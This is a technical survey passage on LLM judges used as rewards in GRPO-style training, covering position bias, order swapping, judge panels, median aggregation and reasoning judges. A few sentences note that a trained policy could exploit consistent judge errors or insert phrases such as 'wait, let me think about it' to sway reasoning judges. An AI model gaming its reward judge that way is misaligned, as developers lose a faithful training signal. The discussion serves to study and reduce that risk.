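Many judges only name a winner. If X's lead is larger than the position bias b, the judge picks the same winner in both orders. If it is smaller, the two orders give different winners and the pair counts as a tie. For such a pair, a single call in random order picks each response with equal probability. Both methods give the same expected reward as long as a tie counts as half a win for each side. This holds for any kind of position bias, because the expected result of a random-order call is the average over the two orders.

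Hard verdicts lose information, though, because a small real lead and no lead at all both end as a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, kept more of it by using the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible verdicts. Suppose a judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X is first and 40% when it is second. The two named winners conflict, but the average is 65%, which still favours X. In their tests, the mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to explain its reasoning before naming the better answer, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%. The method requires access to the probabilities but no extra calls.

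Judging one random order is no longer equivalent to averaging both orders when the training algorithm transforms the rewards non-linearly. The main example is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, this division leaves only the sign of the difference. Suppose the judge reports a graded lead, and X is ahead of Y by d, which is smaller than the position bias b. Averaging both orders gives a small positive lead, which GRPO turns into a full-sized push toward X. A random order gives either d + b or d − b, which have opposite signs, so the policy gets full-sized pushes toward X and Y equally often, which cancel on average and add only noise.

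Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose a group has eight equally good rollouts, and the judge always picks the first answer when two are equally good. Judging each pair in both orders makes every comparison a tie, so all the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. With one random order per pair, each rollout's win rate comes from seven coin flips and typically differs from one half by about 0.19. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes these random differences count as much as those in a group with a real winner. Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect with noisy pointwise scores, when a group's rollouts have become too similar for the judge to separate. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, leaves out the division, so random differences stay small, which is a good reason to use it when judging in random order.

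Knockouts are also non-linear. A chance result in the first round can eliminate a strong rollout, and no later comparison in that tournament will correct it. Zhang and colleagues judged every match in both orders and added the scores, so their seeded knockout takes 28 calls, as many as judging all pairs in a single order. They compared it with all pairs in both orders, which takes 56 calls, so it remains unclear whether the bracket or a balanced schedule makes better use of 28 calls. Yang and colleagues shuffled the rollouts and judged each match only once.

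### Evidence on random orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe Rubric-ARM, a system in which one model writes a rubric for each prompt and a second uses it to judge pairs of answers. They shuffled the two answers at random while training the judge, and report that this greatly reduced its position bias. When they used the trained judge to reward a policy, they compared each rollout with a greedy anchor and ran the judge with the answers in both orders. A rollout scored 1 if it won in both orders, ½ if it won in one and 0 if it lost in both, so eight rollouts required 16 judge calls.

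Rubric-ARM supports random order for training a judge but doesn't test it for rewarding a policy. Besides making the verdicts fairer, judging each pair in both orders may also have given GRPO more variation in reward to learn from. With an anchor in a fixed position, a hard verdict sorts rollouts into two classes, and if the bias is strong, nearly all of them may land in the same one. The second order adds a middle class. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once with random order and once with both orders.

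Research on position bias in pointwise judges offers evidence on how many orders are enough. A pointwise judge sees only one answer, but its rubric often lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour options at particular places in this list. They rotated a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in each place, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost none.

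Each judge was then called ten times per answer, with either a balanced set of orders, ten random orders, or the same order every time. Balanced and random orders gave statistically indistinguishable agreement with human ratings in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Balanced orders beat the repeated order in 8 of the 12, mainly for judges with strong bias. Where extra orders helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

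This supports the claim that random orders can replace exact balance, at least when the program averages several calls for each answer. It is weaker evidence about a single random call. In training, part of this bias should cancel if all the rollouts in a group share the same list, but not all of it will, because changing the order of the options changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts.

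### How large position bias is

The case for a second call depends on the size of b, and published measurements disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine correction strategies on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. To measure position bias, Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and allowed ties. The bias score, the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, never exceeded 0.04. The same kind of score for style, measured on formatted and plain versions of the same answers, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Swapping the order changed the style scores by at most 0.06, as expected for a content bias.

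Swapping alone raised agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on 400 pairs from the MT-Bench conversation benchmark. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly right and the other is superficially attractive, swapping significantly lowered accuracy for three judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%, and Llama from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Those losses come largely from Soumik's scoring rule, which recorded a tie when the two orders conflicted and counted the tie as wrong. If ties earned half credit, the swapped accuracy would equal the average accuracy of the two single orders. A training program therefore avoids most of this loss if it treats a conflict as half a win for each side, but it would incur the full loss if it discarded conflicting pairs that a single call often judged correctly.

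The best strategy on MT-Bench combined order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%. Reasoning in a single call raised Claude to 65.2%, so more than half of its gain didn't require a second call with the answers swapped.

Other results suggest a much stronger dependence on order, including the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge*. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to tell valid mathematical proofs from subtly broken ones, and counted a pairwise verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 got 59.8% right, compared with 70.1% when it scored each proof separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 25.2% and GPT-4o 23.1%, close to the 25% a judge would get by guessing independently in each order. Those two models each had a position bias of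 0.04 or less in Soumik's test.

The two findings are compatible. Soumik's test shows the judge identical answers, so it measures bias when the judge can easily call a tie. The order decides the verdict when the judge has to choose and can't see which answer is better, that is, when d is smaller than b. Soumik's data also suggest this. Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with a tie on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs after swapping, though it will have declared some of those ties in both orders. For the proof results, Ulusan and colleagues sampled verdicts with some randomness, so a judge could contradict itself even if the order stayed the same.

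Difficult cases matter more in training because the rollouts in a group all come from the same policy and are often close in quality. A developer can measure the effect of position by having the judge compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's rollouts in both orders, and also twice in the same order. If verdicts change more often when the order is swapped than when the same call is repeated, the excess is due to position. The test needs a negligible fraction of the judge calls in a training run, and it would make sense to repeat it as the policy improves and its rollouts become more alike.

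### Judges trained to ignore order

The remaining option is to remove the bias from the judge, so that one call in any order is enough. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a modified form of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter judge this way on about 10,000 pairs of answers to reasoning problems, each with one correct answer. For each pair, the judge wrote 32 verdicts, 16 with the answers in one order and 16 in the other. Each verdict's advantage was the sum of two terms, one comparing it with all 32 verdicts, which penalises a judge that does well only in one order, and one comparing it with the 16 from the same order.

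The judge was tested on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs, and the method was compared with simpler ones. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

| Training | Relative training time | Consistency | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting judge) | – | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO, correct answer first in half of the pairs | 1 | 73.4% | 52.0% |
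| Ordinary GRPO, every pair included in both orders | 2 | 77.7% | 51.7% |
| J4R's method | 1 | 81.1% | 56.9% |

Training the judge takes extra compute once, while swapping requires a second call for every comparison in every run. The trained judge still reversed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order was swapped.

J4R's expected accuracy is only slightly higher than the starting judge's when each pair is judged once, in random order. A judge that reverses itself when the order is swapped is right in one of the two orders, so the expected accuracy of a single call is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share of reversals. That gives 64.7% for the starting judge and 66.3% for J4R, a difference too small to be meaningful on 350 pairs. The share of pairs on which the judge was wrong in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. On the larger benchmark that Xu, Zhou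 and colleagues built, with 1,483 pairs, expected accuracy is 53.4% for the starting judge and 54.8% for J4R, and the share wrong in both orders rose from 30.9% to 35.5%.

Much of the training's effect, then, was to replace verdicts that changed with the order of the responses with consistent ones, some right and some wrong. This improves evaluation because the verdicts no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order. The benefit for reinforcement learning is less clear, because a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones.

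The gains may also not carry over to the open-ended tasks that most need a judge. After training on reasoning problems, the judge's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions. A developer who wants an order-invariant judge for essays or advice would probably have to train it on pairs of such responses, which have no answer key.

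## Panels and repeated sampling

Judging a pair in both orders does not reduce content bias. A developer who has the budget for more calls could instead ask one judge the same question several times, or ask several judges once each. The two methods take the same number of calls, but they average out different errors.

### Which errors extra calls remove

Part of a judge's error is random noise, which changes from call to call. Part is bias peculiar to that judge, and the rest is bias that all the judges share. If these parts have variances E, U and C, the mean of n verdicts has an error variance of

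$$C + U + \frac{E}{n}\ \text{ for } n \text{ calls to one judge,}\qquad C + \frac{U}{n} + \frac{E}{n}\ \text{ for one call to each of } n \text{ judges.}$$

Repeated sampling therefore leaves all of a judge's bias in place, and a panel leaves the bias that its members share.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little if its answers are consistent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, put the questions in LLMBar to the same judge several times. Errors on repeated calls correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one call, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with five. Using five times the compute raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which still left it less accurate than guessing.

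More verdicts can't correct a bias, even when they cover new prompts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared pairs of AI systems, including 23 pairs on which human voters had a clear preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human preference on 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. At every sample size tested, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match it on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16.

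### The effective number of judges

Suppose each of n judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent judges would give σ²/n, so the panel is worth

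$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for strong judges, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 and 0.60 on two datasets for a panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model.

| Judges, with ρ = 0.6 | Effective number | Error variance (one judge = 1) | Advantages with the wrong sign |
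|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 3 / 2.2 = 1.36 | 0.73 | 11% |
| 5 | 5 / 3.4 = 1.47 | 0.68 | 10% |
| No limit | 1.67 | 0.60 | 8% |

The last column applies a model of judge noise from *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) to a rollout that is truly one standard deviation better than the mean of its group of eight. It assumes that a single judge's errors are normally distributed and as large as the real differences in the group. The judge's noise then gives this rollout a negative advantage 14% of the time. Three independent judges would reduce that to 3%, but three judges with correlated errors reduce it only to 11%.

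Training on more groups also averages out such errors. In the worked example, going from one pointwise judge to three raises the compute per rollout, including the policy's own compute, from 13,800N to 20,600N operations. With one judge, the same compute would train the policy on 49% more groups. That would reduce the variance from all random errors by a third, while the panel reduces only the judge's part, by 27%. The main reason to use a panel in training is therefore to average out consistent biases that differ between its members.

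For those, the panel has the average of its members' biases. If three judges add 1.2, 0.3 and 0 points for bullet points, the panel adds 0.5, which is better than the first judge but worse than the other two. The same thing happens with accuracy. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of the five judges failed on three of the 23 pairs. Three of the judges failed on more, but Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed on only one each.

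Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, likewise found that a nine-model panel scored 77.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. On a second such test, the panel beat its best member by 0.2 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of three or four judges on seven datasets and found no clear gain over the best single judge on any of them.

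A developer needs human labels to know which judge is best. With a few hundred, it may make more sense to find that judge and call it once than to use a panel. A developer who has no labels can use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

### Where the savings came from

A panel of small models can cost less than one large judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) pooled the verdicts of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, to reduce both bias and cost. Together the three cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30. The panel also agreed better with human annotators than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets. On one of them, Natural Questions, its agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.763, compared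 with 0.627 for GPT-4.

The saving came from using smaller models. A panel of three saves money only if its members cost, on average, less than a third as much as the judge they replace. Much of the gain in agreement didn't require a panel. Haiku alone reached an agreement of 0.749, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725.

The more recent *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compares two panels with the same number of judges but different model sizes. Four AI agents attempted 75 expert-written tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. Two panels of five open models then each decided by majority vote whether each answer met each criterion. The frontier panel had large models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, and the compact panel had models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

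The frontier panel cost $0.064 per criterion and the compact panel $0.0019, about 97% less. The compact judges used 11,200 tokens per criterion instead of 28,400, and each token cost about one-thirteenth as much. Judging one criterion across the worked example's 4.1 million rollouts would cost about $262,000 with the frontier panel and $7,800 with the compact one.

The two panels agreed on only 83.7% of decisions. The compact panel split three to two on 30.7% of decisions, compared with 8.9% for the frontier panel. Adding up the criteria removed many of the differences, and the two panels gave the same score to 70% to 87% of tasks.

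Looram and colleagues had no human labels, so their results don't show which panel was right. For training, it matters more whether the differences between panels are random or systematic. For three of the agents, the panels' average scores differed by less than three points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the compact panel's average was 37.3 and the frontier panel's was 49.6. This comparison covers only 46 tasks, but a policy could learn to exploit or avoid whatever caused such a gap.

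### One faulty member

Most panels average their members' scores, so one faulty judge can badly distort the result. If one judge's scores are wrong by D on average in a fraction α of cases, and the other n − 1 judges are unbiased, the mean is off by αD/n on average. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, point out that this error has no upper limit if D has none, however many judges there are. A fixed scale limits the error, but it can still be large enough to spoil a group.

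If three judges score an answer 7, 7 and 8 out of nine, the mean is 7.33. If the program can't read the third reply and records a zero, the mean falls to 4.67, which would put a good answer near the bottom of most groups. On one of the benchmarks that Acharya and colleagues used, 3.4% of replies were unreadable on average. At that rate, if failures are independent, 56% of groups with eight rollouts and three judges would contain at least one unreadable reply.

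Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

Here y_i is the list of scores that judge i gives for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. The program starts from the mean and recomputes it repeatedly, giving less weight to judges far from the current estimate. This takes microseconds. With a single attribute, the result is the ordinary median, so scores of 7, 7 and 0 give 7. With several attributes, the method can also discount a judge whose scores each look plausible but, taken together, are far from the other judges' scores.

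Acharya and colleagues tested the method by replacing 30% of the judges' scores with random extremes. On one dataset, a three-judge panel with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same conditions. The geometric median and the mean differed much less when the faulty scores were all zeros. With no artificial faults, the geometric median was up to 6.4% worse than the mean.

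A panel of three judges can tolerate one faulty member but not two, so the method doesn't help against a bias that most of the panel shares. Discarding unreadable replies would also remove the zeros without a new formula. The median of three whole-number grades is a whole number, so a panel that uses the median for a single score loses the finer-grained rewards that averaging produces.

### Rotating the judges

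A developer can get a panel's average bias with no more calls than a single judge needs by rotating through the panel's members. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MT-Bench with five judges and five judge calls per question. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model ranked first 51% of the time. Having all five judges score one answer per question reduced this to 27%, and having each judge score a different answer reduced it to 20%. Rotation did better because the same number of calls covered more answers.

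In group-relative training, the judge should change between groups but not within a group, because some judges give higher scores than others. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 gave Llama 3.3 70B's answers an average of 6.90 out of ten, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 8.58. If each scored part of a group, that difference would affect the advantages, but it cancels if one judge scores the whole group.

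In the worked example, judging would take a third of the policy's compute with rotation and as much as the policy with a full panel of three. The developer would still need enough memory to hold all the judges. Zhu and colleagues tested only benchmark scores, so the benefit for training is an inference from the arithmetic.

### Ties within a group

Averaging verdicts also makes rewards more fine-grained, a benefit unrelated to bias. A judge that answers pass or fail can give only two rewards, while the mean of three such judges can take four values and the mean of five can take six. When a single judge passes all eight rollouts in a group, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If a second judge fails two of them, the averaged rewards differ and the policy can learn from the group. A majority vote loses this information because a three-to-two pass and a unanimous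 pass earn the same reward.

The extra detail is useful only if it reflects quality. Suppose three judges grade eight rollouts, and the only fail is from one judge on one rollout. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if all three judges had failed it. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem for rewards that average the choices of up to 40 people. One training run with such rewards became unstable after about 850 steps, but another trained normally. Dr. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the division.

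Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured ties and then tested the trained policies. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with eight rollouts and a rubric for each question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. They changed how a single judge gave its verdicts and didn't test panels. The table averages their results over all policies, judges and subjects. The tie rates cover the first 80 training steps, and a larger model graded the final policies.

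| How the judge marks the rubric | Tied pairs | Groups with all rewards equal | Average policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call, critique then true/false | 32.6% | 5.5% | 34.6% |
| One criterion per call, true/false then critique | 35.1% | 7.4% | 35.6% |
| One criterion per call, true/false only | 40.5% | 12.5% | 35.0% |
| All criteria in one call, critique then true/false | 42.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
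| One criterion per call, rating from 0 to 10 | fewer than with true/false in all 8 settings | fewer in 7 of 8 | 35.4% |

Marking the whole rubric in one call saved compute but produced the most ties and the lowest scores. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B with the weaker judge on scientific questions. The share of groups lost to equal rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's score on the held-out science questions fell from 51.6% to 49.4%.

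Ties don't fully explain the differences in policy scores, though. Judges that gave only a true/false verdict produced more than twice as many uniform groups as those that wrote a critique first, yet the policies trained with the verdict-only judges scored slightly higher. Most of the differences in average score are about a point, so the order of the methods could easily change with other models.

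Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, and they need no additional judge calls. Wang and colleagues found that taking the mean of the judge's score distribution, which also needs no additional calls, can separate answers that tie on the judge's most likely score. Widening the scale from 9 to 99 points also greatly reduced ties in their tests, except when they used the most likely score as the verdict. A developer who mainly wants fewer ties can try these changes before using a panel.

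## Judges that reason before the verdict

In the worked example, reasoning before the verdict raised the price of judging far more than it raised the number of operations. It raises the waiting time even more.

### Why reasoning is slow

Counting operations and measuring time give very different estimates of how much reasoning adds, even for the same small model, Qwen3-4B. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) counted operations and found that reasoning multiplied them by 1.82 on average. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed a judge trained from this model. An immediate verdict took 47 milliseconds and a reasoned one took 21.5 seconds, about 460 times as long. The two papers used different prompts and training, but not different enough to explain the gap between 1.82 and 460.

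Extra GPUs let more verdicts run at once, but they don't make any single verdict finish much sooner, because the judge generates its reasoning one token at a time. Splitting the model across several GPUs speeds up each token somewhat, though the GPUs then need time to exchange results. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for language models, concludes that extra compute can't remove the delay from the longest outputs, because memory speed limits generation. The calls in order swapping and panels, however, are independent, so with enough GPUs six short calls take about as long as one.

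The longest chain of reasoning in a batch affects training speed more than the average one, because most training programs wait for the whole batch of rewards. *StageBreaker* (2026), a paper on training video generators, describes this wait even in systems that score each video as soon as it is ready.

Suppose the lengths of the judge's reasoning chains follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1,000 tokens, and about two-thirds of them are between 600 and 1,650 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the median verdict takes 20 seconds. In a batch of 4,096 rollouts with one verdict each, the longest chain would be about 5,700 tokens and take nearly two minutes. With 21 judge calls per rollout, the longest of the 86,000 chains would be about 8,300 tokens and take nearly three minutes.

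The same problem occurs when policies generate rollouts. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that the GPUs spent 46% to 82% of the generation time working on a single unfinished sequence.

A limit on the length of the reasoning would shorten the wait but cut off some chains before the verdict. In the example above, a limit of 3,000 tokens would cut off 1.4% of them. With one call per rollout, about 11% of groups of eight would then lack at least one reward, so the program would need a fallback, such as making the judge give its verdict immediately.

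Reserving more GPUs for the judge can be wasteful. In *RollPacker* (2025), the GPUs that held a 7-billion-parameter judge used about 22.6% of their processing capacity on average, because rollouts reached the judge in small batches.

### Better accuracy or less bias

Reasoning could make a judge's verdicts more consistent in two ways. In the order-swapping notation, the judge rates answer X higher by d and adds b to whichever answer comes first. Reasoning could increase d by helping the judge distinguish the answers' quality, which makes order matter less but leaves b unchanged, or it could reduce b by weakening the bias. A smaller b is more valuable for training because the bias determines which of two rollouts of similar quality wins.

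Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency across the two orders from 83.4% to 91.3%. When they had another model pad the wrong answers with extra text, reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 73.9% to 83.5%. The results by category suggest that much of the gain in order consistency came from a larger d.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning |
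|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

On mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category, accuracy and consistency both rose by about 20 points. A judge that works out which solution is correct will choose it in either position. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose by one point and consistency didn't change.

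Reasoning was still an efficient use of operations. It raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, while three repeated samples without reasoning tripled the operations and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. Safety was an exception, because a rubric without reasoning reached 95.3% accuracy there with only 1.26 times the baseline's operations.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of a smaller b. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that doesn't reason at length, on four sets of human preferences. R1 averaged 73% accuracy and V3 71%. V3 was 20 to 54 points more accurate when the better answer came second than when it came first, while R1's gap was only 3 to 25 points. Better accuracy can't explain much of that reduction, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

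R1 was still easy to influence. On one of the sets, a false statement that most people preferred the wrong answer cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% and V3's from 70% to 25%. Wang, Lou and colleagues also found a bias that seems to come from reasoning itself. When they inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, reasoning judges favoured the later answer more often. This could matter in training, because a policy might learn to put such phrases in its answers.

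RM-Bench offers a way to separate style bias from accuracy. In its easy pairs the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. A judge that ignored style would do about equally well on both. Wu and colleagues list results for many models, including these:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
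| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 91.8% | 44.8% | 47.0 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (reasoning) | 91.7% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B judge, immediate verdict | 79.4% | 81.5% | −2.1 |
| The same judge with reasoning | 89.5% | 87.4% | 2.1 |

Wu and colleagues' judge had almost no style gap even when it answered immediately, so its training data or the pairwise format must be responsible. Reasoning made this judge more accurate on both kinds of pair but left the gap about the same. The first three rows seem to show that reasoning removes most of the style bias, but some of reasoning judges' advantage over scalar models on hard pairs may have little to do with reasoning.

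More reasoning can reduce position bias or increase it. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, their statistic for position bias in the rating scale fell from 151 to 43 and then rose to 58. Wang, Zhang and Choi found fewer extreme order effects when GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged without a chain of thought. A chain of thought tends to push the verdict's probabilities toward 0 or 1.

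### Asking the judge to check for bias

A developer can also direct the reasoning at a particular bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing so on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The first adds a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt. In the second, which the paper calls self-debiasing, the judge gives an ordinary verdict, analyses whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again. The tests covered seven biases, with 500 examples each.

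Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The largest gain was for Gemma on padded answers, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's consistency across orders, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The warning raised gpt-oss-120b's consistency to 83.9% but lowered Claude's from 87.4% to 85.6%.

The warning worked better than self-debiasing against fabricated citations for all three models. Claude's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% with the warning and to 84.4% with self-debiasing. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, and self-debiasing corrected 28. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it typically recognised that the citation was fake but still called the verdict unbiased.

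These tests can't distinguish a fair judge from one that overcorrects. Yin and colleagues always attached the fake citations to the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every citation would score perfectly. A policy trained with that judge would learn to leave out genuine citations too. Their tests of confident wording and formatting have the same design. Before using either method in training, a developer should also test pairs in which the better answer has the citation or the formatting.

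Self-debiasing also adds latency because the judge must finish a verdict before reviewing it, whereas the two calls of an order swap can run in parallel. Yin and colleagues point out that caching can spare the judge from reprocessing the same context, but the judge still has to generate the review. The warning needs only a few extra input tokens, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Reasoning only when needed

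Wu and colleagues built their judge to reason only about the pairs it finds difficult. One model gives both the immediate and the reasoned verdicts, in these steps:

1. The model reads the question and both answers, and the program reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Wu and colleagues trained this immediate verdict on 20,000 pairs with known preferences. They also penalised the model for giving probability to any other token.
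2. The program computes two measures of confidence,

$$C^I = |P(A)-P(B)|, \qquad C^T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{x \in \text{top 20}} \log P(x).$$

The sum covers the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. C^I is high when the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the other, and C^T is high when the model is very unlikely to write anything except A or B. If the model is confident enough, the program accepts the immediate verdict. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the thresholds are 0.642 for C^I and 15.1 for C^T. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a C^I of 0.8, which passes its threshold, while 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.5, which doesn't. Otherwise, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons before giving its final verdict. Wu and colleagues trained this mode with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted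 one.

The paper's formula triggers reasoning only when both measures fall below their thresholds. Its results better fit a stricter rule, in which the judge skips reasoning only if both measures are high, because using either measure alone saved more tokens than using both. The published formula could not produce that result if the thresholds were the same.

Since the word "tie" is the only new input, the server can reuse the cached values for the rest of the prompt. Reusing them cut the delay before the first token of reasoning from 94 to 36 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the reasoning takes about 27 seconds. Nearly all the savings come from pairs that skip reasoning.

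| Benchmark (8B judge) | Accuracy, always immediate | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning when needed | Share that skip reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 35.4% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 9.7% | 6.2% |

Across the three benchmarks, the judge averaged 84.3% accuracy, no lower than when it always reasoned, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. On JudgeBench, the hardest of the three, it saved only about 6% of tokens. Reasoning there corrected 180 of the 700 immediate verdicts but changed 127 correct ones to wrong ones.

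The savings shrink on difficult material because the judge is rarely confident about it. On the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, where reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy by 14.1 points, the judge saved only 4.7% of the tokens, compared with 80.8% on the safety pairs, where reasoning added 1.3 points. The pairs judged without reasoning also tend to be those that would have needed less of it, so skipping reasoning on 35% of the pairs in RM-Bench saved only 22% of the tokens.

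In training, the savings may be closer to those on JudgeBench, because the rollouts in a group are often hard to tell apart. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the type of task. On RM-Bench's chat questions, reasoning added only about one point for either size of judge, and the smaller judge saved 34% of the tokens. A developer who trains a policy on everyday conversation might therefore need little reasoning, but the large gain that Jayarao and colleagues found on Chat Hard is a reason to test this first.

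Skipping the reasoning on some pairs mainly saves GPU time and may not shorten a training step. Wu and colleagues cut the average time per pair from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds this way, but they judged one pair at a time. A training batch will almost always contain some pairs that need reasoning, and the update can't start until the longest chain of reasoning is finished.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between samples to decide when to reason. Its system, E-GRM, generates five answers in parallel without step-by-step reasoning. If at least four agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chooses the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-GRM skipped the reasoning 58% of the time. This cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the operations from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion, both by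 about a third. The paper's text gives larger reductions, of 62% and 49%, which don't match these measurements. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%.

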